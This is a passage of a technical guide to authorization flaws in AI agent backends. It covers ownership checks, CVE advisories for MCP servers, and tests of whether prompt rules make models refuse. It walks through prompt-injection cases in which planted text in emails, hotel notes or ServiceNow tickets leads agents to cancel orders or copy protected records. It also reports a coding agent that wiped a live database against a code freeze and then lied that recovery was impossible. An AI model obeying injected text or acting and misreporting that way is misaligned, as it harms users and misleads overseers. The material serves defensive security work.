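Their assumption was also never entirely true of the web. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is logged in. The browser attaches her session cookie automatically, so the request arrives with her authority even though an outsider composed it. If it names one of her own orders, an ownership check passes. Web developers added a separate defence, such as an unpredictable token that the site puts in its own pages and expects back with each request, which a page on another site can't supply.

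CSRF is therefore a closer precedent than IDOR for the problem of an outsider choosing among the user's own records, but its remedy doesn't carry over easily. The CSRF token works because the genuine and forged requests come from different pages. An agent's genuine and manipulated calls come from the same model, through the same application, in the same session, so a token would accompany both.

### Authority and intent

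An ownership check establishes that the requesting user has the authority to perform an action on a record, but not that she intended it. On a website the two usually go together, because Alice clicks the button next to the order she wants to cancel. An agent, however, can use her authority to do something she didn't intend. Suppose she asks it to summarise an email, and text in the email causes it to cancel ORD-1002, another of her orders. Every check passes, because the session and the order are hers and she is allowed to cancel it.

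*Verdict*, fissible's package for authorizing agents' actions in applications built on the Laravel web framework, applies the application's own policies before an action runs. In the documentation, fissible warns that an injected instruction can still select any record within the user's authority, and recommends relying on a person's confirmation as the control for consequential actions.

The more records a user may access, the more this matters. Baig and colleagues express the exposure as a formula:

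```
Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) for every tenant t in E(p)
```

*p* is the user, E(*p*) is the set of tenants whose data that user may access, and Rows(*t*) is the data of tenant *t*. The formula applies when a tool takes a tenant ID and the server validates it correctly. For someone who works for one hotel, the union is that hotel's data. For a manager with 40 hotels, a single bad instruction can reach the data of all 40, even if the manager opened the chat to ask about one.

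The researchers tested this on a hotel-management system, with a user who was entitled to access three tenants and was working in one. Three of the four researchers work for the company that operates the system. In 41 trials, the user's message gave a plausible business reason for fetching another hotel's figures. The agents tried to fetch them in 26 trials, and the server complied every time. In the other 15, all with newer GPT-5.6 models, the agents declined. Some readers would call the server's 26 responses correct, because the user had asked for the data and the server was supposed to serve any hotel the user was entitled to. The trials in which the researchers hid the instruction in a guest's note are stronger evidence. Agents followed it nine times, and the server complied each time, although the user had not asked for the other hotel's data.

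A test on ServiceNow shows how this can expose a record to someone who has no right to it. AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, created a user who could submit support tickets but not read other people's. That user submitted a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then had an agent that categorised tickets process it, and that agent enlisted a second one that could read and update records. The second agent copied text from a ticket the user could not open into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

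Accounts differ on whose privileges the agents used. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes a secondary agent "with higher privileges". But AppOmni writes that the agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction unless an administrator configures them otherwise. The Hacker News (2025) repeats this, and ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* gives the same default. The second agent had more powerful tools, but both agents acted with the administrator's rights rather than those of the user who wrote the instructions.

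ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company said the system was operating "as designed", updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left communication between agents on by default. The reply is accurate about authority, because the administrator was allowed to read the first ticket and edit the second, so a correct check on each call would have approved both. Even so, someone read a ticket that ServiceNow's own rules had closed to them. Checking each record separately can't detect this, because the harm came from moving text from one record to the other, which step 6 of the trace would show.

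*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) sets a standard that would cover the case. It distinguishes between a call that fits the tool's schema and one that is authorized, which requires that the task, the purpose and the destination all permit the operation and the information supplied. The administrator's agent could properly read the protected ticket, but the other user's ticket was not a permitted destination for its text.

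ServiceNow's role masking reduces the problem but does not remove it. When an agent runs as a dynamic user, a mask limits it to the invoking user's roles that are also on an approved list. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role, and a mask that excluded administrative roles could have prevented that. The same mask would probably not have protected the copied ticket, because an agent that categorises tickets needs a role that lets it read them.

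David C recommends a stricter rule: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the administrator's agent would have lost access to the protected ticket as soon as it read the planted one, because the planted ticket's author couldn't access the protected ticket. But the agent would also lose the administrator's rights for legitimate work. If only staff may change a ticket's category, an agent that has just read a customer's ticket could no longer categorise it.

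Authority and intent vary independently, so an auditor of the shop's agent has four cases to consider:

| | Alice intended this choice | Alice did not intend this choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own record** | She asks about ORD-1001. The ownership check passes, and she gets what she wanted. | Text in an email causes the agent to cancel her order ORD-1002. The ownership check passes, and only a separate control on intent can stop the cancellation. |
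| **Another person's record** | She enters ORD-2001 to find out Bruno's address. The ownership check refuses. | The agent takes ORD-2001 from a ticket search. The ownership check refuses, and the shop should fix the search. |

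## Where agent backends have repeated the mistake

During 2026, several agent products turned out to act on an ID without adequately checking it. In some products the ID identified a workspace for the agent to search, and in others a session, a background job or a whole server of tools. An auditor who looks only at order and account numbers could miss most of these flaws, so it helps to sort the cases by what the unchecked ID identified.

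Sorting them this way also shows who supplied the ID. A model may fill in a workspace ID as a tool argument, in which case anything in its input can influence which ID it supplies. Session IDs normally come from ordinary client software. In one widely reported flaw in an AI product, no model was involved in choosing the ID.

### Workspace and task IDs in tool arguments

Grackle is a program that runs AI agents on tasks in separate workspaces. An agent can receive a "scoped" token, a credential that should confine it to one workspace. GCVE's *GHSA-647H-P824-99W7* (2026), an advisory from March, identifies two tools that did not enforce this limit, `knowledge_search` and `knowledge_get_node`. Both read from a workspace's knowledge graph, a store of linked pieces of information, and accepted any `workspaceId` the agent supplied, so an agent confined to one workspace could read another's data.

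Grackle's developers had put both tools on the list of those open to scoped agents, which settles only function-level authorization. The handlers never received the caller's details, so they had nothing to compare the workspace ID with. Another tool in the same file, `knowledge_create_node`, worked correctly. It received the caller's details and, for a scoped agent, replaced the workspace ID in the tool call with the one tied to the token. The fix applies the same rule to the two faulty tools. In simplified form:

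```
if caller.is_scoped:
    workspace_id = caller.workspace_id or ""
else:
    workspace_id = requested_workspace_id or ""
```

This code overwrites a wrong ID instead of refusing it. An agent that asks for workspace B gets results from workspace A, and the model may present A's data as B's. Nothing leaks, but a refusal would be easier to notice in a log. If a scoped token has no workspace attached, the backend must read the empty string as "no workspace", not "no filter". Grackle had a bug of this kind. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a machine-written summary of a later advisory, scoped tokens without a workspace could read the tasks in every workspace.

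For operators who could not upgrade immediately, the March advisory recommended removing the two tools from the scoped list or not using scoped tokens where there was more than one workspace. It mentions no exploitation. GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.6 out of 10, partly for a high impact on data integrity, although the two tools as described only read data. An auditor deciding what to fix first should read the description as well as the score.

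The later advisory, from July 2026, covers tools that make changes. According to GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026), Grackle enforced authorization separately inside each tool, and several tools omitted a check that similar tools made. OffSeq names five of them: `task_update`, `task_delete`, `task_resume`, `session_kill` and `session_resume`. Grackle arranges tasks in a hierarchy, and the missing check should have confirmed that the target was the agent's own task or session, or one beneath it. Without the check, an agent could delete a task belonging to its sibling or parent, either because the agent was malicious or because a prompt injection had manipulated it.

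Grackle's MCP server called the backend with its full API key, and the backend did not check which agent had made the request, so nothing behind the tools would have stopped it. The server was therefore a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If the backend had received the agent's own token and checked it, an omission in one tool would have done much less harm.

As of 12 July 2026, GitLab's entry listed every version up to 0.132.1 as affected and gave no solution. It is unclear whether the developers have since fixed the flaw. In its summary, OffSeq advises operators to restrict scoped agents in the meantime, and developers to add the check to all five tools and eventually move it into shared code. OffSeq also reports that only the tests called Grackle's function for revoking scoped tokens, so a stolen token would keep working until it expired.

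The two advisories came only 14 weeks apart. The March fix repaired two handlers by copying a correct neighbouring handler, but other handlers in the same product had a similar gap or gained one soon afterwards. The July findings came from an audit that grouped them as a "systemic" pattern. The practical way to find such gaps in another backend is to list all the tools that accept the same kind of ID and compare their checks side by side. This quickly reveals a missing check that a reviewer can miss when reading one tool alone.

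A server can also identify the caller correctly and then not use the result. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests of a gateway that stores memories for groups of agents called fleets. Under the gateway's rules, an agent needed a trust level of at least 2 to read another fleet's memories. When the researchers used an agent with trust level 1 to request another fleet's row by ID, the gateway returned it.

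A key that belongs to a whole tenant does not identify an agent, so the gateway could not have applied a rule about individual agents to a request made with that kind of key. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers used a key tied to a single agent and confirmed that the gateway identified the agent. The code that fetched a row by ID still did not apply the rule. After a fix on 31 May 2026, the researchers repeated the test, and none of 36 requests for another fleet's rows succeeded.

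### Session, task and server IDs

The MCP Python SDK is a library for building MCP servers. A flaw in it can expose a server's users even if the server's own tool handlers check every record correctly. Version 1.27.2 fixed two such flaws, each with its own CVE number.

CVE-2026-52870 concerns MCP tasks, which are jobs a client can start and come back to later. According to Checkmarx's *Missing Authorization*, the SDK's default task handlers identified each task only by its ID and did not record which session created it. Any connected client could therefore list other clients' tasks, read their results or cancel them. Random task IDs would not have helped, because the server gave the IDs out on request. The flaw affected only servers whose developers had enabled the SDK's experimental task support.

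CVE-2026-52869 concerns the session, the server's record of a continuing connection with one client. The client sends a session ID with each request so that the server can find that record. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) explains that the server looked up the session by ID alone, without checking that the request came from whoever had created the session. Another user with a valid login who learned or guessed the ID could send messages into the session. Checkmarx scores this flaw at 7.1 and the one in tasks at 7.6. This flaw scores lower partly because an attacker must first obtain a session ID.

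The repaired SDK records who created each session. If someone else presents the session ID, the server gives the same "not found" response as for an ID that does not exist, so the response does not reveal that the ID is valid. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-52869* warns that upgrading may not be enough for hosted services in which many people share one OAuth client, a single registered application through which they all connect. Unless the service's token verifier also reports the individual user, the SDK can identify only the application. It then treats Alice and Bruno as the same caller, and Bruno's request passes the check on Alice's session. Developers who replaced the SDK's built-in authentication with their own must add an equivalent check.

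OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 52869* lists exploitation as "none", meaning the assessors knew of none. The two flaws are connected in an audit of a server built on the SDK, because if the server links each task to a session, the task is only as well protected as the session. An auditor should therefore confirm that each session belongs to a single user before relying on the link.

Two other products failed to check an ID that named an entire MCP server. One was MCPHub, a program for managing many MCP servers in one place. Ordinary users were supposed to reach only the servers they owned. MCPHub enforced that rule when they listed servers or edited a server's settings, but not when they ran a tool, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-79750* (2026). Any logged-in user could therefore run tools on other users' servers, even servers that didn't appear in their own list. The CVE describes a demonstration in which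 this gave access to files on the host machine, including another user's secrets, and made the server send requests to other systems on the user's behalf. The demonstration shows that the flaw could be exploited, but it is not evidence that anyone attacked real users.

This was at least MCPHub's second flaw of this kind. Snyk's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key Affecting @samanhappy/mcphub package* (2026) covers an earlier one, CVE-2025-13822, which version 0.11.0 fixed. Every release from 0.11.0 to 1.0.29 included that fix, but the tool-execution API still lacked an authorization check.

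Obot provides a gateway that connects an organisation's users to MCP servers. An administrator can restrict a server to certain groups, but the gateway's connection endpoint did not enforce the restriction. Any logged-in user who had a server's ID could connect to the server and call its tools, according to GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026). The advisory mentions no exploitation.

Both products had the rule but did not apply it in the code that mattered most. MCPHub's server list may have made the product look safe, much like the page in MITRE's invoice example. An unchecked server ID can also do more damage than an unchecked order number, because it leads to all of the server's tools, and those tools may hold the owner's keys to a file store or cloud account. When Bruno runs a tool on Alice's server, the cloud service receives Alice's key and treats the request as hers. Even a correct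 ownership check at the cloud service would pass, so only the hub or gateway can refuse Bruno.

This table gives the details an auditor needs to identify an affected installation. The last column covers only published evidence of exploitation, so "none reported" does not rule out that someone used the flaw unnoticed.

| Product | What the unchecked ID named | Affected versions | Fix | Evidence of exploitation |
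|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grackle, March 2026 | A workspace | Before 0.70.2 | 0.70.2 | None reported |
| Grackle, July 2026 | A task or session | Up to 0.132.1 | None listed on 12 July 2026 | None reported |
| Shared-memory gateway | A stored memory | Not given | 31 May 2026 | Researchers' own test |
| MCP Python SDK, CVE-2026-52870 | A task | 1.23.0 up to, but not including, 1.27.2 | 1.27.2 | None reported |
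| MCP Python SDK, CVE-2026-52869 | A session | Before 1.27.2 | 1.27.2 | Recorded as "none" |
| MCPHub, CVE-2026-79750 | An MCP server | Before 1.0.30 | 1.0.30 | Demonstration only |
| Obot | An MCP server | Before 0.21.1 | 0.21.1 | None reported |

Two more entries from July 2026 carry MITRE's code CWE-639. Snyk's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key Affecting mcp package* (2026) describes CVE-2026-67431, a flaw in the official MCP library for Ruby. Snyk records a proof of concept for the flaw, which version 0.23.0 fixed. Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting n8n-mcp package* (2026) describes CVE-2026-54052, a flaw in a connector between MCP and the workflow-automation product n8n. Version 2.56.1 of the connector fixed it.

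### Lovable, Asana and flaws that need no agent

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary web flaws. In April 2026 a security researcher claimed that anyone with a free account on Lovable, a platform for building software with AI, could view source code, login credentials and chat histories from other people's projects by sending a few API requests. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*, which draws on reporting by The Register, describes the alleged cause as BOLA.

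Lovable at first denied that there had been a data breach. It said the visible data belonged to projects set to "public" and that its documentation had been unclear. In a second statement, the company admitted that its first explanation was inadequate and called it understandable that users had assumed "public" applied only to the finished application, when it also covered the chats behind it. Someone had already reported the problem through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, but the report went no further because the visibility looked like intended behaviour. Lovable has since closed off access to the chats. It also said users could always have made their projects private, although not all of them had that option in the past.

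The researcher says the server failed to check whether a user had the right to see a project, while the company says the server applied a rule that allowed more than users expected. As Techzine relays them, neither account includes the number of projects outsiders opened. An auditor could run into the same disagreement on any service with shared or public records, because a test can show that Bruno is able to read Alice's chat but not whether he should be. Unless someone writes down the intended rule before the test begins, a reviewer may dismiss a correct report, as happened here.

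On either account, the person making the requests chose which project to open, and neither a model nor injected text influenced the choice. The API would have been just as exposed if Lovable's customers had written all their code by hand. The case is therefore good evidence that companies selling AI products still make an old web mistake, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a model fills in a tool argument.

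The mistake is still common elsewhere. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) sorts more than 100 bug-bounty disclosures into types. In one type, an attacker reads another user's object by supplying an ID that they already know or can easily predict. For example, a user of the file-sharing product Nextcloud could substitute a colleague's username and read private out-of-office details, including a travel destination and phone number. In another type, the attacker changes or deletes another user's object. Grackle's March and July flaws differ in the same way.

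The published accounts of Asana's June 2025 incident do not establish that it belongs with the agent cases, though it appears to. Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in its MCP server on 4 June and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in another. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, the exposure lasted about a month. Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data involved. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

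None of these accounts identifies an unchecked ID as the cause. The bug might have been a missing ownership check, but other mistakes can produce the same result. A server might cache Alice's answer without recording which tenant it belongs to, then return it to Bruno. Bruno would not have supplied anyone else's ID, and an ownership check on the database query would not have helped, because his request would never have reached the database. Until Asana or someone else publishes the cause, the incident is best classed as a failure to keep tenants apart.

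### How common the flaw is

Different developers have made the same mistake in different agent products, but these cases aren't enough to estimate what share of agent backends have the flaw. That would require knowing how many comparable backends people have examined for it, including those where the check was correct, but advisories cover only the failures that someone found and chose to publish.

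The record of failures is incomplete, as it is for web APIs. Flaws in private backends seldom appear in it, and similar flaws are filed under different classification codes. A search for CWE-639 would find CVE-2026-52869, the MCPHub flaw and Grackle's July advisory. It would miss Grackle's March flaw and the one in Obot, which GitLab lists under the broader code for improper access control. It would also miss the flaw in MCP tasks, which Checkmarx lists as missing authorization.

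Several research groups have collected known flaws in MCP software, but these collections have the same limitation. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24 validated vulnerabilities reported up to February 2026 and finds that most involve poor input validation. None of the six it examines in detail is a missing ownership check. That is weak evidence that missing ownership checks are rare, because all the MCP advisories described above appeared after the collection ends.

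For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), researchers gathered 100 MCP server projects to study how developers describe their tools, and separately assembled 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers. They included those 45 servers because of their vulnerabilities, so dividing 45 by 100 would not give a failure rate.

Surveys of live servers can show how common a problem is, but they measure problems other than broken object-level authorization. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 servers and reports that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in the login process of each. These findings are serious, but they concern the login, and a login did not protect the Postal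 Service's account records. Some of the servers without a login may also offer only public information, such as weather forecasts.

Padilla (2026) reports a higher figure in *Exposed by Design*. He tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8%, about 380, did not use OAuth. The two percentages are compatible because a server without OAuth may still require another credential, such as an API key. Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including database injection and path traversal. But he modelled the attacker as an outsider without an account, whereas a typical BOLA test starts with a legitimate user who asks for someone else's record.

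His survey also suggests that any rate would soon be out of date. He confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6% of them had disappeared when he checked again three days later. A sample of public servers therefore includes many short-lived ones, and it leaves out the internal backends that a shop or hospital might use to connect an agent to its customer records.

The closest published figure may come from *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of MCP servers that confuse one caller with another. It found that the three developers with the most servers also had the highest number of vulnerable ones, about a third of their servers. This figure covers only three prolific developers and a related flaw, so it can't be applied to agent backends in general. The more useful finding for an auditor is that many of the vulnerable servers did have an authorization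 check, but it relied on a wrong assumption about who was calling. Even after the upgrade, a hosted service using the MCP Python SDK could have the same problem if its tokens identified only the shared application.

Nobody has measured how common the flaw itself is, partly because it is harder to test for than a missing login. A scanner can find a missing login with one request, but finding a missing ownership check takes a test with two users, as it does on the web. Trying other people's record IDs instead would mean reading strangers' data. In the authentication study, the researchers used their own accounts and did not use the tokens they obtained to access real users' data. A similar study could estimate the rate ethically by drawing a random sample of servers that hold several users' records, creating two test accounts on each, and counting the servers on which one account could reach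 the other's records.

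## Whether the model can be relied on to refuse

A developer who finds an unchecked handler might leave it unchanged and instead tell the model whose records it may open. For the shop, that means adding one sentence to the system prompt: "Only open orders that belong to the customer in this chat." This takes a minute and needs no change to the order service, which may belong to another team or an outside supplier. But the handler would still return ORD-2001 to any agent that requested it, so Bruno's privacy would depend entirely on the model not requesting it.

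### What a sentence in the prompt can do

Models follow many of the policies in their prompts. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) prints the reasoning of a customer-service agent that compares a customer's details with the stored profile. The email and billing address match, which is enough under its policy. The agent then identifies internal risk flags in the profile that it must not share, and concludes that it should tell the customer only that the case needs a specialised review. A developer would need some effort to write that judgement as code. However, the backend had already sent the flags to the model, so only the model's compliance with its policy kept them from the customer.

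Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how much a prompt helps. They gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had one version for plain chat and others in which the model had tools, such as one that retrieves a patient record. The researchers took the requests that a model refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. These are the results under ordinary wording, without extra pressure on the model:

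| Model | Neutral system prompt | System prompt with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% |
| Command-R-7B | 8% | 4% |

The reminders lowered the rate for every model, but by very different amounts. Behaviour in chat did not reliably predict behaviour with tools. Qwen refused about 75% of the harmful requests in chat, almost the highest share of the five models, but still had the widest gap. Command-R's low rates are weak evidence of safety because it seldom used tools at all. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

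The percentages don't apply directly to the shop. None of the five models is a frontier model, and the requests were for obvious misuse, whereas a request to look up an order seems ordinary. Part of the gap may also come from wording, since the versions with tools named the tool to use. But the study does give an auditor good reason not to assume that the agent would refuse to reveal Bruno's order just because the model refuses in chat.

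### The Verdict storefront test

Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* (August 2026) describes a test much closer to the shop's situation. The developer of Verdict, the authorization package for Laravel, built a small fake storefront and gave an agent tools to look up and cancel orders. He asked the agent to do each with a stranger's order, testing three models with and without an authorization check in the tools.

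Without the check, the frontier model refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. With it, none of the three models leaked anything, and customers could still ask about their own orders. According to the title of the developer's write-up, Sonnet 5 read another customer's order 100 times out of 100 without the check and never with it. Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, is presumably the frontier model in Pixelworx's account.

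The developer wrote the guard and chose the test requests, so he had an interest in finding ones that unguarded models would fail. That interest matters less for the guarded result, which follows from code that anyone can inspect. fissible's *verdict-storefront*, the developer's public demonstration, lets a visitor sign in as Alice, ask for Bruno's order and see the server refuse. By default it replays recorded tool calls, so it shows how the guard behaves but not how often a model goes along with such a request. fissible says so and refers readers to the Verdict project's evaluation document for figures on the models.

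What the unguarded result means depends on the system prompt. If the prompt didn't say whose orders the agent could open, the model broke no rule by completing the lookups. The test would then show what a model does without such a rule, which is useful to know, but not whether it would obey the shop's sentence. An auditor should check the prompt before citing the 100 reads as evidence against the shortcut.

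Pixelworx, which sells AI development services, also reports that the most heavily aligned of the three models leaked more consistently than a smaller open-weights model. It concludes that better training "didn't even shrink" the gap. Three models are too few to support that conclusion, and a small model may leak less because it often fails to call the tool, as Command-R did.

### Ownership rules in τ-bench

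*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Its retail part resembles the shop, with 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. A developer might take a high score on the benchmark as evidence that a model respects the boundaries between customers.

Some of the benchmark's restrictions are checks in the tools, and others exist only as policy text. The paper's example of a check is an ownership rule under which the tool returns a payment-not-found error if the agent supplies a payment ID that is not in the user's profile. Its example of a rule in the text is the airline's baggage allowance, which varies with membership and cabin class. The agent has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for, and the booking tool accepts the agent's number.

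The shop needs a different rule, which is that an order must belong to the customer in the conversation. The benchmark's tool for returning items takes an order ID, a list of item IDs and a payment ID, none of which identifies that customer. The tool could use the owner's user ID in each order record to check that the payment method belongs to the order's owner, but that check would pass if the model supplied both Bruno's order ID and Bruno's payment ID. Unless the surrounding software gives the tool the customer's identity separately, only the policy text can stop one customer's agent from acting on another customer's order.

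The scoring would not show whether the model followed such a policy when reading records. It compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues note that the agent may call various read tools along the way. An agent could open Bruno's order, then correctly return Alice's water bottle, and still receive full marks. Eight of the 15 retail tools don't write to the database, so calling them can't affect the database comparison.

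### Why a lookup might pass when a cancellation doesn't

Nobody has established why the frontier model in the storefront test treated the two requests differently. Pixelworx says the cancellation triggered something in the model's training, while the lookup seemed like the tool's normal job. This is plausible, since refusal training focuses on requests that look harmful, but the test did not examine it.

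Another hypothesis is that the model often can't identify a record's owner until it has read the record. Nothing in "ORD-2001" identifies Bruno. If his name appears only in the lookup result, the model already has his details by the time it sees the name, and a helpful agent may pass them on. But before a cancellation, the agent may look up the order, see the name and stop. The tester could distinguish between the two explanations by stating in the conversation that ORD-2001 belongs to Bruno. The model should then refuse more lookups if missing information is the cause, but the statement should make less difference if lookups pass because they look harmless.

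Other evidence suggests that models seldom question a read. *EAIR* (2026) studied agents working together in business settings. In one test, the person making the request was not authorized to see certain fields but received them in 70 of 90 episodes. The agents had a channel for asking whether access was authorized but used it in only six. The study concerns restricted fields rather than other customers' orders, but in both cases the model would have had to question a request for information that looked routine.

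Some tests had contrary results. Quarkslab's medical assistant followed its one-sentence rule until it encountered a hidden instruction, and newer GPT-5.6 models declined reads in the hotel tests by Baig and colleagues. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies authorization at the moment an action takes effect. In its preliminary runs, Sonnet's provider refused a read twice and allowed a different read on the third attempt.

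Models also don't always refuse destructive actions. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent that had been told repeatedly to observe a code freeze. On the ninth day of the project, it ran a destructive change against the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that the records could not be restored. The pattern in the storefront test is therefore too weak to justify putting authorization checks only on the tools that read data and relying on the model to refuse improper cancellations.

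### What 100 trials without a leak prove

Suppose the shop adds its sentence to the prompt, has testers ask for other customers' orders in 100 trials, and finds no leaks. If each trial leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^100. The highest leak rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

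```
(1 - p)^100 = 0.05
p           = 1 - 0.05^(1/100)
            ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%
```

A shop that receives 2,000 such requests a month could pass this test and still leak about 60 orders a month. More trials lower the limit slowly. The limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

A bad result is much more conclusive. By the same reasoning, 100 reads in 100 trials put the true rate for that model and setup above about 97%. A hundred trials can therefore show that the shop must not rely on the model, but can't show that relying on it is acceptable.

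The calculation assumes that the testers notice every leak. In *EAIR*, an exact search for planted values found leaks in 32 episodes, whereas a model acting as judge found them in 70. The search missed paraphrases, such as a restricted forecast that an agent reported as "18% unfavorable variance". If the shop's search missed leaks at the same rate, its 100 clean trials would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6.5%. A tester who reads only the model's replies can also record a leak that never happened. In one of the recorded runs in fissible's demonstration, a search returns only Alice's order, but the model tells her it is Bruno's.

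Refusals are also unlikely to be independent. Repeating one request 100 times shows how the model responds to that request, but is little guide to how it will respond to a different one. τ-bench reports *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly, with the model nearly always succeeding at some and often failing at others. GPT-4o is an old model and these are scores for whole tasks, but refusals may vary just as much from one wording to another.

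An attacker will look for a wording that the model will obey. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of asking for Bruno's order, and the model always refuses 999 of them and always obeys one. The average leak rate is 0.1%, and a tester who tries 100 of the 1,000 at random has a 90% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who finds it can use it for every order in the shop.

Repeated attempts can work even if the attacker never looks for a better wording. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one leak. At one message every ten seconds, that takes a little over eight hours. The shop could slow this down by limiting the number of messages, but its evidence that the model refuses would still no longer apply whenever the shop changed the prompt or the provider replaced the model.

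### A check in the handler

Nothing Alice writes can change the comparison in the corrected `get_order` handler, so the handler refuses her requests for ORD-2001 however she words them. fissible points out that a retry goes through the same checks, so repeating a denied request doesn't help. There is no leak rate to estimate as long as the comparison is correct and always runs.

Laravel News' *Laravel Tutorials* reaches the same conclusion with a different support agent. It adds several layers of protection, including a screen for unsafe messages and a filter that removes items such as credit card numbers from replies, but identifies limiting the order tool to the signed-in user as the fix that closes the data leak. Filtering out card numbers would not protect Bruno's address or the contents of his parcel.

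A check written in code is reliable only for the tools that call it. In *My safety guard protected 2 tools and trusted the other 20*, a developer describes an MCP server that lets an agent control his logged-in Safari browser. The agent was supposed to touch only the tabs it had opened. He put the check in a wrapper used by the tools for clicking and filling in forms, but most of the other tools didn't go through that wrapper. It took three audits to find out how little the check covered.

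One sentence in a prompt could have covered all 22 tools, which is an advantage. But an auditor can read the code, list the tools that bypass a check and fix them one by one. No similar inspection of a model shows which requests it will refuse. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a method is far off. The researchers found an internal signal associated with refusal that helped predict unsafe tool calls. When they strengthened it enough to eliminate nearly all of those calls, the models also stopped making legitimate ones or produced worse output.

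A model that often refuses still reduces the number of unauthorized requests that reach the server. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports how often models attempted unauthorized actions in a sandbox, and warns that this is not a breach rate. The two rates differ by the attempts that the server stops. A handler without an authorization check stops none, so every attempt to read an existing order succeeds.

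If the shop can't repair `get_order` immediately, it should remove the tool from the agent until it can, as Grackle's March advisory recommended for its two faulty tools. After the repair, a sentence in the prompt is worth adding for requests that the server has no grounds to refuse. For example, the server had no grounds to refuse the request for the hotel figures that the GPT-5.6 models declined to fetch, because the user was entitled to them.

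## Designing tools so that an ID cannot reach another user's record

The ownership check in `get_order` protects one tool with one argument. An agent may have dozens of tools, and some take several record IDs at once. A team can cover them all by working in this order:

1. List every argument that names an object.
2. For each one, choose a treatment: take the target from the session, search only the user's own records, use a temporary handle, or load the record and apply a sharing policy.
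3. Put the check in code that every tool call must pass through.
4. Extend it to searches, bulk requests and records that sit inside other records.
5. Give the same answer for a forbidden record as for a missing one.
6. Before any change, check the user's rights again as part of the write.
7. Ask the user to confirm consequential actions on her own records.

### Listing the arguments

A list of the arguments that identify records should include parent IDs, tenant IDs and user IDs as well as obvious ones such as `order_id`, because changing any of them changes which records the server looks at. It should also include values that don't look like IDs, such as email addresses that identify accounts, file paths, and the cursor that fetches the next page of a search, which may contain a customer number.

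MITRE suggests first checking the places that retrieve user-specific data, such as search screens, to see whether someone outside the system can control the key, perhaps through a hidden form field or an unencrypted cookie. In an agent backend, the closest equivalent of a hidden field is a value that the application adds after the model writes the tool call. That value is trustworthy only if the application took it from its own stored state.

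For the shop, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Tool | Argument | What it names | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_profile` | `user_id` | An account | Remove it and use the session |
| `get_order` | `order_id` | One of the customer's orders | Search only her orders |
| `open_attachment` | `file_id` | A file from an earlier search | Replace it with a handle |
| `track_order` | `order_id` | An order that someone may have shared | Load it and apply the sharing policy |
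| `search_orders` | `customer_id` | The customer whose orders to search | Remove it and use the session |
| `return_item` | `order_id`, `item_id` | An order and an item in it | Search her orders, then that order's items |

### Four treatments, worked on two orders

If a request has only one sensible target, the developer can remove the argument. Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a profile page whose address contains the user's own ID. The server doesn't need that ID, just as Quarkslab's shorter tool didn't need a patient ID. The same approach works for an order if Alice opens the chat from that order's page:

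```
function start_chat(session, order_id):      # Alice clicks "Help with this order"
    user = authenticate(session)
    order = user.orders.find(order_id)
    if order is empty: return "not found"
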